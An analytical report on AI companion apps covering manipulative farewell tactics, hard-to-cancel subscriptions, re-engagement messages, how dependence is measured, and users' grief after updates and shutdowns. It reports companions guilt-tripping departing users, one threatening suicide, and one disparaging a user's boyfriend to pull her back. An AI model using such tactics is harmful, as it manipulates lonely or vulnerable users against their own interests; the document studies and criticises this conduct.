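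Without the result for enjoyment, a company could say that people stayed because they were having fun. The result for guilt is less informative. The researchers had doubted that guilt would matter, since people mostly feel it toward someone they are close to, and 15 minutes with Jessie is too short to become very close. Some of the Reddit users studied by Namvarpour and colleagues felt guilty toward their companions, so guilt may play a larger role in keeping long-term users than this experiment suggests.

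The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept talking, 50 for each tactic. In 75.4% of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. Many participants were polite (42.8%), some were curious (30.5%), and fewer objected (14.8%). Everyone who kept talking after the curiosity hook showed curiosity. After the mock restraint, about a third objected, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?", but more stayed polite, including one person who offered to come back after eight that evening.

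So much of what the experiment counted as engagement was people trying to leave. A company that judges its product by the number of messages would count a second goodbye as a success, although for the user it is an extra step in leaving. Unlike ordinary users, the participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and they had just finished a paid task, which may have made them keener to go than someone chatting in their own time.

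### Five minutes or fifteen

If manipulative farewells worked by making people afraid of losing what they had put into the relationship, they should work better on people who had put in more. The third study tested this with 1,160 Americans chosen to resemble the national population. Participants chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes and then got either a neutral farewell or the curiosity hook.

The hook worked again, and its effect did not differ with the length of the earlier chat. With about 290 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. This is better evidence against the "they were having fun" defense than the first experiment, because it compares randomly assigned groups directly.

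The curiosity hook can therefore keep someone talking even if they downloaded the app five minutes ago and have no investment in it. The audited apps were already using such tactics after four exchanges. Because the hook also doesn't make the conversation more enjoyable, it is a clear barrier to exit.

Investment may still affect how people react to a manipulative farewell, because the experiment only compared 5 minutes of conversation with 15. If Dana talks to her companion for half an hour each evening, after two years she has spent 365 hours with it, or 1,460 times as long as the people in the longer condition spent with Jessie. They also had no nightly ritual with Jessie and no reason to expect to meet her again.

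The study also tested only the curiosity hook, which probably depends on closeness less than any other tactic. "Please don't leave, I need you!" could be much harder to ignore from a companion that Dana has confided in for two years than from a stranger. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that much longer or more intimate relationships could strengthen tactics based on guilt or obligation. The curiosity hook could instead become less effective, because after two years Dana may have learned that the "one more thing" is never very interesting.

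### Will users punish it?

A company might avoid manipulative farewells if they drove customers away. In the last study, 1,137 people imagined using a fictional company's app and read a single goodbye and the app's reply. Their ratings included how likely they would be to stop using the app.

The average intention to quit was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after the mock restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. It was 43 after the curiosity hook, which didn't reliably differ from the neutral reply. The hook also made people no more inclined than the neutral reply did to warn others about the app, to hold the company liable or to think that it deserved a lawsuit. Of these tactics, the curiosity hook kept people talking longest and seemed to bother them least, so using it may not hurt a company's business.

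This conclusion is tentative. The neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", is rather cold for a companion, so the hook might have done worse against the warm farewell from the first experiment. Participants also read the hook only once, and someone who gets it every week might become annoyed. Nobody has compared actual cancellations.

Participants in the last study rated the hook, like all the other tactics, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed something but not minded enough to leave. This partly contradicts De Freitas, who says in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation.

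Noticing manipulation may still help people resist it. De Freitas's 2026 abstract for a talk on *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports that people who perceive an intention to manipulate them are less likely to stay out of curiosity, which he calls a cognitive defense. This defense is unlikely to be complete, since *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognized a manipulative design said it influenced them anyway. Teaching users about this tactic would probably reduce its effect without removing it. According to Karpas, most of the recent American state bills on chatbot safety focus on reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot. That seems less promising, because the participants who stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing" already knew they were talking to one.

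The mix of tactics in the audit is some evidence that the companies didn't plan them carefully. Of the five tactics tested, emotional neglect was the least effective at keeping people talking and nearly the most annoying, yet the apps used it more often than the curiosity hook. A company that had tested which replies to a goodbye were most profitable would presumably use the curiosity hook more. The researchers don't know whether the replies come from developers' instructions, from training that rewards engagement, or from something nobody intended.

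The study still appears to be a working paper, and nobody outside the team seems to have repeated its experiments. The team's second experiment did replicate the result for the curiosity hook, which is the most important one.

### Canceling a subscription

Under a flat subscription, keeping a user in a conversation for another minute earns nothing unless it makes them less likely to cancel later, and no study has shown that it does. De Freitas and colleagues describe companion apps as having very long sessions but losing many users over time. Delaying a cancellation, by contrast, brings in money directly. At $10 a month, delaying 1,000 cancellations by one month brings in $10,000.

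For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. These were the most widely used apps that focus on simulated relationships and let users customize their companion. On each app, a researcher followed a script that included signing up, paying for a subscription and canceling it. Two researchers then independently reviewed the recordings and marked anything that worked against the user.

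They found that only one of the five apps, Nomi, gave clear information about how to unsubscribe. A reviewer of Linky on Google's app store complained that "you can't cancel subscriptions". That probably isn't literally true, since people who subscribe through an app store can usually cancel in the store's settings, but they have to know to look there. All five apps also use virtual currencies, which tend to leave users with a small balance they can spend only by staying.

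The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Replika asked, "what's making you want to cancel our chats?" and Linky asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's reply was slightly reproachful, but ended with the character walking away. Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression. Nomi's reply was the most emotional: "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply".

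Nomi's companion made the strongest plea, although Nomi was the only app the researchers didn't fault for hiding how to unsubscribe. A company can have a clear cancellation page and a companion that begs users to stay, or the reverse, so little can be inferred about one from the other. This comparison uses single replies to new accounts, and other users may get different ones.

Replika has the companion ask departing users for a reason, which turns a decision about a payment into a conversation about the relationship. Many companies ask departing customers the same question, and it would be unremarkable on a form. Users can avoid the conversation by going straight to the settings, but someone who thinks of the companion as a partner may feel they owe it an explanation first.

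Rauh and colleagues don't report how many steps or minutes each cancellation took, so their study can't show how difficult it was to cancel. They also count a design as a dark pattern if it benefits the company at the user's expense, whatever the company intended. Applying this definition requires judgment, and the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a design was a dark pattern or ordinary marketing.

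Regulators have already faced this problem with dating services. Chen and Hiniker describe how Match Group used notifications along the lines of "someone likes you" to get people to return or subscribe. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained an order that restricts Match's deceptive advertising and requires it to make canceling simpler. Neither measure depends on whether the affection comes from a person or a program.

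### Deleting a companion

Ending the relationship is the hardest of the three exits to define. A user can stop talking to a companion but leave it in the app, where they can easily start talking to it again at any time, or delete it and lose any memory that the app doesn't let them export.

One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said her last conversation with the companion "made me second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. When she logged in again several years later to look up old chats for the study, the companion greeted her by saying how much it had missed her. When another woman tried to end her relationship with a character based on a book, the character threatened suicide.

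Deleting an app can be hard simply because the user likes it. The 20-year-old man who thought his $40 was well spent also tried to give up Kindroid, another companion app, but went back because his companions could wave and move their mouths when they talked. In the investment model, this is satisfaction rather than a barrier to leaving, even though he had wanted to stay away.

Little research examines how companion apps handle account deletion, but social media offers a comparison. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) examined the settings that platforms offer teenagers. All of the platforms let users delete their accounts, but deletion became permanent only after 30 days, and logging back in during that time could cancel the request. TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat also required users to verify their account first. Instagram had the longest route. One participant found the right option there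 without a hint, but others searched for a long time or needed the researchers' help. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work on social media that found other obstacles, such as platforms allowing deletion only from a desktop browser or keeping account data indefinitely.

A waiting period before deletion protects people whose accounts have been hacked and people who act in a bad moment. Some companion users might be glad of it, since people who leave a companion sometimes go back, as the man who tried to give up Kindroid did. But treating a login during that period as a change of mind is a problem. Someone who opens the app on day 20 to reread an old conversation hasn't necessarily decided to keep the account, and the company could ask them.

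This rule would be especially effective in a companion app, because the companion can message the user. If it wrote on day 20 to say it missed the user, and they opened the app to read the message, that could cancel the deletion. No study seems to have examined whether any companion app combines this rule with such messages.

### Messages that call users back

Companion apps send messages even to users who are only temporarily away. Rauh and colleagues left five apps unused for 4 hours and then for 25, and recorded what they sent. All five encouraged regular visits, for example with notifications or with a companion that expressed worry about the user's absence. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency for opening the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it for turning on notifications.

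Linky was the most insistent, sending dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. Turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. HiWaifu showed a pop-up with similar characters every time the user closed a chat.

Some messages use what the companion has learned about the user. According to Chen and Hiniker, a 21-year-old woman told her Character.AI companion about her real boyfriend. When she went to visit him, the companion sent notifications asking "why are you with a person and not me right now?" and claiming "I could be better". These messages both urged her to return to the app and disparaged her boyfriend, her best alternative to the companion. She disliked them, but she was still in the relationship with the companion when she took part in the study.

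Other users are more sympathetic. The woman who used Maoxiang suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat. But she also thought the companion might need her, because it could feel alive only while they were talking. On that view, it is unkind to ignore a notification or to leave by no longer replying.

A message from a companion can also be welcome. When one young man left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear that night how his studying had gone. A human partner might say the same, and the message didn't delay him. A reminder the user has asked for, such as one to take medication, is a service. Messages that continue after someone has tried to stop them are harder to defend. The user who turned off unprompted messages still got a notification most days.

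It is unknown how many people return because of these messages. A company could find out by sending the messages to a random half of the users who have stopped opening the app, but no company seems to have published such a test.

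## Dependence: what it is, how common it is and what it does

A person depends on an AI companion when it supplies something they need, such as company or a way to calm down at night, and they can't get it elsewhere or believe they can't. Someone who keeps returning to a companion they tried to leave may depend on it, but they may also just like it or open it out of habit.

Beliefs about alternatives count because people act on them. A man who is sure his sister would find his problems boring won't call her, even if she would be glad to hear from him. He depends on his AI companion as much as a man with no sister does, though he would be much easier to help.

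Dana, the invented user from the earlier examples, is committed but not dependent, because she knows her two old friends would be better company.

### Two test cases

Suppose an illness keeps Ruth at home and her friends live far away. She spends an hour with her AI companion every afternoon and is more cheerful afterward. Paul has plenty of friends. He stopped enjoying his companion months ago, but he still talks to it until two in the morning and has deleted and reinstalled the app three times.

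| | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use: spending a lot of time | Yes | Yes |
| Attachment: a bond that gives comfort and makes separation painful | Probably | Not necessarily |
| Commitment: intending to stay | Yes | No |
| Dependence: having no other way to meet the need | Yes | Only if he believes nothing else would help |
| Addiction: losing control despite harm | No | He shows signs of it |

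Ruth is dependent on her companion and better off for it. A definition of dependence should allow for this, since people also depend on wheelchairs and hearing aids. Her dependence does leave her exposed, because she would have no alternative if the company changed the companion or tripled the price. That lack of alternatives is what makes her dependent, but it doesn't mean she should stop using the companion.

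Paul is worse off but may not be dependent. If he knows that a friend's company would do him as much good, his problem is that he can't control his use of the companion. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) calls this problematic use, a pattern that someone finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of their life.

A test for dependence alone would therefore pick out Ruth and could miss Paul. Ruth would benefit from more alternatives, such as visitors, while Paul needs help to stop.

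### How researchers measure it

Researchers use several methods, and none of them covers the whole definition.

| Method | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the bond | "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" | Whether this is a problem, and whether anyone else could help |
| Questions about control | Losing sleep to the chatbot or hiding its use from others | People who rely on it without any trouble |
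| Distress on separation | "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" | Why they are sad, and whether it passes |
| Failed attempts to cut down | Trying to use it less without success | Anyone who has never tried |
| Signs in conversation logs | A message saying that the user prefers the chatbot to people | Life outside the chat, and use of other apps |

The first example comes from a questionnaire called the Large Language Model Dependency Scale. Its statements about relationships, which *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) lists in English and Spanish, also include "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". Ruth would agree with both statements, so a high score might show only that she has an AI companion and likes it. Other statements on the scale are about decisions and tasks. Someone who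 feels nothing for the chatbot could agree with one of these, "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", which is quoted here from the English version in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026).

A statement that Chen and colleagues drafted for their scale of emotional bonds comes closer to the definition: "I feel this AI plays an indispensable role in my emotional life." Agreeing with it implies that nothing else could replace the AI, but doesn't show whether the user has tried anything else.

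The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, published in 2024, is better at identifying people like Paul. It covers preoccupation with the chatbot, difficulty regulating use, interference with sleep and work, and use to relieve anxiety. Suh and colleagues' score for problematic use leaves out two of the clearest signs of lost control, irritability when the chatbot is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down. They used a version of the scale without those questions because another questionnaire in their survey covered similar topics.

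Asking people whether they are dependent doesn't solve the problem. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a general chatbot at least once a week. Seventy-four of them agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots, but didn't score as dependent on existing scales. Participants mostly understood dependence as using a chatbot constantly, for efficiency, and handing tasks over to it. When asked whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings, the 74 typically answered 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is closer to no than yes. A student who can't write an email without ChatGPT may well be dependent on it, but in a different way from Ruth.

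Milton and colleagues and Suh and colleagues both cite researchers who warn against treating intensive chatbot use as an illness. On this view, a diagnosis needs evidence of lost control, distress or damage to other parts of life. I find this convincing, because a scale that doesn't distinguish Ruth from Paul would label people as ill for finding something that helps.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

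*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included dependence as one of four main outcomes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, asked American adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured emotional dependence every week with questions about craving, adapted from a scale for dependence on other people.

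Few participants came close to being dependent. After a week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and problematic use was also near the bottom of its scale. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, and those who had ended the study with somewhat higher dependence.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT became more dependent. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use was associated with 0.10 points more dependence at the end of the study, after adjusting for the score in the first week, and 0.04 points more problematic use. These differences are small, and the researchers didn't randomize how long people chatted, so longer chats could have made people more dependent, or people who were becoming dependent could have chatted for longer.

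Among people with the same daily use, those assigned the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than those assigned text, and those assigned the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower. Those assigned personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those free to choose their topics. These results don't fit the simple idea that a more humanlike chatbot and more intimate conversations make people more dependent.

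However, comparing people with the same daily use undoes part of the randomization. People with the expressive voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, probably because they enjoyed it more. Someone who chatted by text for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while an expressive-voice user who did so was typical. This difference could make the voice look safer than it is.

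Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, so the results leave out many people who lost interest. Participants also used the AI for only about five minutes a day, while people like Ruth and Paul talk to a companion for an hour or more.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

In a second trial, closer to what companion apps do, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations to push its replies in one direction. Adding the vector made the chatbot warmer, more humorous and more likely to claim feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold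 and formal. The trial used five settings from −1 to +1, with zero leaving the model unchanged. Unlike an instruction to be friendly, the vector kept working when simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner.

The sample was 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the population. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed to the end. They chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or government policy, with a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't.

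The trial was built around a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. People usually want what they like, but someone with an addiction can crave a drug or a bet that gives them less and less pleasure, which is close to Paul's situation. The researchers measured liking by having participants rate how likeable and engaging the chatbot was after each conversation. They measured wanting with one weekly question about how sad participants were that the week's conversations were over.

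| Rating from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking chatbots compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People liked the relationship-seeking chatbots more, but the advantage faded. They found them 11 points more engaging than the other chatbots in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Sadness about the conversations ending rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by, whereas one would expect them to feel more understood in a deepening friendship.

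Kirk and colleagues then looked at how each person changed over the month. Across all groups, 23.0% came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder about the conversations ending, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot, it was one more for every 11, compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

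The 23.0% figure counts everyone whose liking fell and whose sadness rose, even slightly, including people who debated policy with a cold chatbot, so it is not a rate of dependence. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. People can be sad to finish an evening class they had come to enjoy less, and that sadness isn't quite the same as craving. Nobody asked participants whether they could meet the same needs elsewhere.

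The randomized comparison is stronger evidence. People were 6 points sadder to lose a relationship-seeking chatbot than a relationship-avoiding one, and the ending can't explain that difference because it was the same for everyone.

The trial also tested behavior by letting participants choose at the end whether to finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. Overall, this share didn't reliably differ between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots, so the test only weakly supports the sadness ratings.

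Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderate warmth setting of about +0.5, and the strongest setting put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28 on the same scale, not far below the peak. A company that adjusted its chatbot to whatever users responded to best could reach the peak without intending to make anyone dependent.

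Memory made little difference to any of this, although participants clearly noticed it. Four weeks may be too short for a shared history to matter as much as it does to someone like Dana.

### What four weeks did to people's health

The relationship-seeking chatbots slightly improved people's mood during conversations, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (loneliness and social contact). The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way, so any average effect over four weeks was probably tiny.

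People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no harm and the policy debates did some good. That is possible, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two groups.

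The two trials' results on personal topics seem to conflict. Emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points in the British trial, while personal ones were associated with slightly less dependence in the American trial. This may be partly because one of the two British questions about reliance was whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice that week, and a chatbot gives more usable advice about a quarrel with your boss than about government policy. The American trial compared personal topics with a free choice of topic, and people who could choose may have brought up whatever was troubling them most.

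Longer studies are rare. Suh and colleagues followed up people from a five-week experiment in 2024, in which 89 participants used a chatbot every day for social and emotional purposes and 60 carried on as usual. The daily users became more attached to their chatbots, but neither group reported more dependence, which is a good reason to measure attachment and dependence separately.

A year later, 114 of them answered another survey. Those who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI, whether to escape problems, find company, have fun or get things done, scored higher on problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for more of this link than how often people used it, which fits the view that heavy use is a poor sign of a problem. But the scale for problematic use also asks about turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety, so some of the link comes from overlap between the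 measures. The researchers measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so they can't show that it had grown.

### How common is it?

No published figure seems to measure dependence as defined here. The available rates count quite different things.

| Rate | Among whom | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | Americans aged 18 to 25 who use a chatbot every week | Agreeing that they are dependent on AI chatbots |
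| 23.0% | British adults in a four-week trial | Liking the chatbot less while becoming sadder about the conversations ending |
| 0.15% | People who use ChatGPT in a given week | Signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" |

The first rate is about 170 times the last, so someone could quote the first to alarm people about chatbots or the last to reassure them.

The lowest figure, 0.15%, comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also reports such signs in 0.03% of messages. OpenAI describes emotional reliance as concerning when someone becomes exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This description is stricter than the "potentially heightened" attachment counted in the 0.15%, so some of those people may not meet it.

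ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so 0.15% was at least 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rate. The old rate would give 1.35 million people, but that is a guess, because OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT responds to emotional reliance and had warned that its estimates might shift.

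The rate is also uncertain because the behavior is rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 is heavily attached, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but doesn't say how many. A detector could also miss people who are very attached but never type anything that shows it.

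Most people use ChatGPT for things like work and homework, so the share of flagged users must be higher among those who treat it as a companion. To take an invented figure, if 2% of weekly users treated it that way and all the flagged users were among them, 7.5% of that group would be flagged. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. An average over all users is therefore a poor estimate for that group.

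### Feeling needed by a companion

Interviews and posts show a side of dependence that the questionnaires mostly leave out. *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (Linnea Laestadius and colleagues, 2024), a study of mental health harms from emotional dependence on Replika, found that dependent users often saw the chatbot as having its own needs and emotions that they had to attend to.

Feeling responsible for a companion that seems to need the user is closer to moral commitment (staying out of duty) than to dependence, which is about the user's own needs. But the two can reinforce each other. A lonely person may need to feel needed, and an app that seems to miss them meets that need every day.

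Namvarpour and colleagues, whose study of Reddit posts appeared in September 2026, offer an explanation of how software can produce this feeling. They call it perceived reciprocity and trace it to three things:

- The companion responds to what the user has just said.
- Its memory gives the two of them a shared past.
- It seems to be someone, with feelings and wishes of its own.

None of this requires the companion to feel anything, or the user to believe that it does. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot wasn't real. The third feature, acting upset when a user says they will be away, is also the easiest to remove, because a companion could keep its memory and quick replies without it.

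Some of the posts describe serious harm. One user was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. Others describe real benefits. One user practiced romantic conversations with a companion and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns in a chat and came to understand their gender better. Several valued getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment.

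In a test on 1,000 posts, roughly 95% of those the classifier labeled as relevant to teenagers were relevant, but nobody verified the writers' ages. The posts show what dependence can be like for a young person, but not whether the companion caused the problems people describe alongside it.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Families have sued AI companies after the deaths of young users. Kirk and colleagues cite two press reports from October 2025. *The New York Times* reported on a lawsuit over a teenager who was in love with a Character.AI chatbot and killed himself. The *Financial Times* reported on a lawsuit claiming that OpenAI put user engagement ahead of preventing suicide.

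In February 2026, OpenAI said that a court had brought together mental health cases involving ChatGPT in a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. The company didn't say how many of the cases involve minors. It asked people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out important circumstances. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but a complaint does give only one side's account.

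Lawsuits can bring out evidence that researchers rarely see, such as full chat histories and internal company documents. These may show that a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves or ignored clear warnings, which would be a serious failure whether or not the user was dependent on it. It is much harder to show that a user who died would have lived without the chatbot, because people in despair may turn to one for the same reasons that put them at risk. Court outcomes often don't settle this question either, because a judge who lets a case go ahead decides only that the claims could succeed if proved, and a settlement ends the case without testing them.

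The trials are also too small to show whether chatbot use leads to deaths. If four weeks with a chatbot led to the death of one user in 100,000, a trial of 2,000 people would have only about a 2% chance of including even one such death.

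## Losing a companion: updates, shutdowns and breakups

Ruth, the invented housebound woman who is better off with an AI companion, can do little to make sure she keeps it. The company can change the companion's behavior or close the service, sometimes because a regulator has forced it to. Ruth could also decide to leave. The investment model has different implications for each of these losses.

| Loss | What remains afterward | What the investment model suggests |
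|---|---|---|
| The companion changes | A companion with the same name that behaves differently | Satisfaction falls, and so does investment size if the update wipes out what the user built |
| The company closes the service | Perhaps a copy of the chats | The user is as committed as before but has nothing to stay in |
| A regulator forces a closure | Perhaps a copy of the chats | The same, except that similar services may close too, leaving the user with poorer alternatives |
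| The user leaves | Usually the option of going back | Commitment had already fallen, so the loss should be easier to bear |

Rusbult designed the model to predict who stays in a relationship. Using it to predict how people feel after losing one requires an extra assumption, that the loss hurts more the more committed they were. This is plausible, but it has the odd implication that Dana might well grieve for a companion that no longer made her happy. Her satisfaction was −2, her investments were worth 4 and her best alternative, spending her evenings with her old friends, was worth 0. If the company closed her app tomorrow, she would lose the 4 points of investment but could gain 2 points by seeing her friends instead of talking to the companion, which would leave her 2 points worse off overall.

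### The Replika update

The best evidence on changed companions comes from Replika's removal of erotic role play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) traces the removal to an order from Italy's data protection authority. On February 3, 2023, the authority told Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let anyone who had joined before February 1 go back to the old version.

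De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to identity discontinuity, a user's sense that an updated companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier research suggests that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by morality and personality than by memories. A companion that remembers everything about a user but suddenly rejects them can therefore seem like someone else. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to a sudden divorce.

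Losing a companion to an update differs from bereavement because the chatbot still replies. The user has to work out whether a companion with the same name and memories is the one they knew, and whether they can get the old one back. *"Death" of a Chatbot*, based on a close reading of about 800 Reddit posts, calls this an ambiguous loss, one that a person can neither confirm nor rule out. Users who thought they could reverse a change kept trying to repair the companion, while those who thought it was final tended to look back on the relationship and move on.

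De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction using 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, posts rose from 93 a day to 374, and negative posts from 23 to 141. The mood worsened more than it had in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update that June. Posts mentioning mental health problems increased from 4 to 63, and posts containing the word "refund" from 3 to 321.

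These figures count posts, so they don't show how many users felt grief, and some of the extra posts may have come from users who wrote only when they had something to complain about. The software that sorted the posts by emotion also made mistakes. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labeled as sad, 65 clearly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether. So there was real grief in these communities.

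An experiment gives better evidence of causation, though only for an imagined loss. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and rejecting. Some also read that the company would let them return to the original. Participants then rated how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale.

| After the imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
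|---|---|---|
| The companion is the same | 8 | 16 |
| The companion is cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return reduced mourning for a cold companion by about 12 points. It increased mourning when the companion had not changed, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden difference.

An upgrade can also feel like a loss. In another experiment, with 302 users, average mourning was 14 when they imagined no change to their companion and 21 when they imagined it had become better at understanding language. It was 40 when the upgraded companion could also talk to over 8,000 other users at the same time and be in love with over 600 of them. Most participants agreed that this companion was technically more capable. A company that tests only an update's performance could therefore miss the change that users mind most.

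Identity discontinuity also led to more mourning among subscribers. De Freitas and colleagues treat a subscription as a sign of investment, so this result fits the investment model, but people who pay for a companion may already have been more attached to it before subscribing.

Some users leave when their companion changes. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion distant, the user felt rejected and quit entirely. Teenagers in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) gave stricter filters as one reason for quitting Character.AI, and one left after the filters began to block even hugs. An update can therefore end a relationship that a parent couldn't,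 though it may do so by making the user miserable.

### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was partly an update and partly a shutdown, since ChatGPT stayed open but the model behind some people's companions was removed. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the older model, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. After thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It later set the final shutdown for February 13, 2026.

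Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in August that suddenly withdrawing models people "depended on in their workflows was a mistake", The Guardian reported. His wording fits the loss of a tool better than the loss of a partner. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* argues that Altman's remarks about delusion treated genuine emotions as a sickness, an attitude that many users found condescending.

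People experienced GPT-4o's withdrawal as a change or a death depending on what they thought their companion was. One user quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, who had an "AI family" on GPT-4o, expected the GPT-5 versions to have all the same memories, but said "they wouldn't be the same beings I made those memories with."

De Freitas and others have since compared the Replika and ChatGPT updates in *Nature Human Behaviour*. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that they analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT communities. Among posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas noted that such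 words are not a clinical assessment and that Reddit users probably use the chatbots more than most people do.

Comparing the two cases can't show that advance notice made the reaction to GPT-5 smaller. OpenAI had advertised the model beforehand, while Replika's users had no warning, but the two groups of users also differ. Replika's communities are full of people with companions, whereas most people use ChatGPT for other things. Users who hear that a new model is coming also don't necessarily know that they will lose the old one.

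The return of GPT-4o gave its users about six more months with it, but not all of them were ready to give it up when that time ended. Fortune (2026) reported in February that some were trying to build their own version through OpenAI's developer interface, where the model was still available.

### When a service closes

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users learned they had one week left with their companions. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, quickly organized a study in which 58 users answered open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure.

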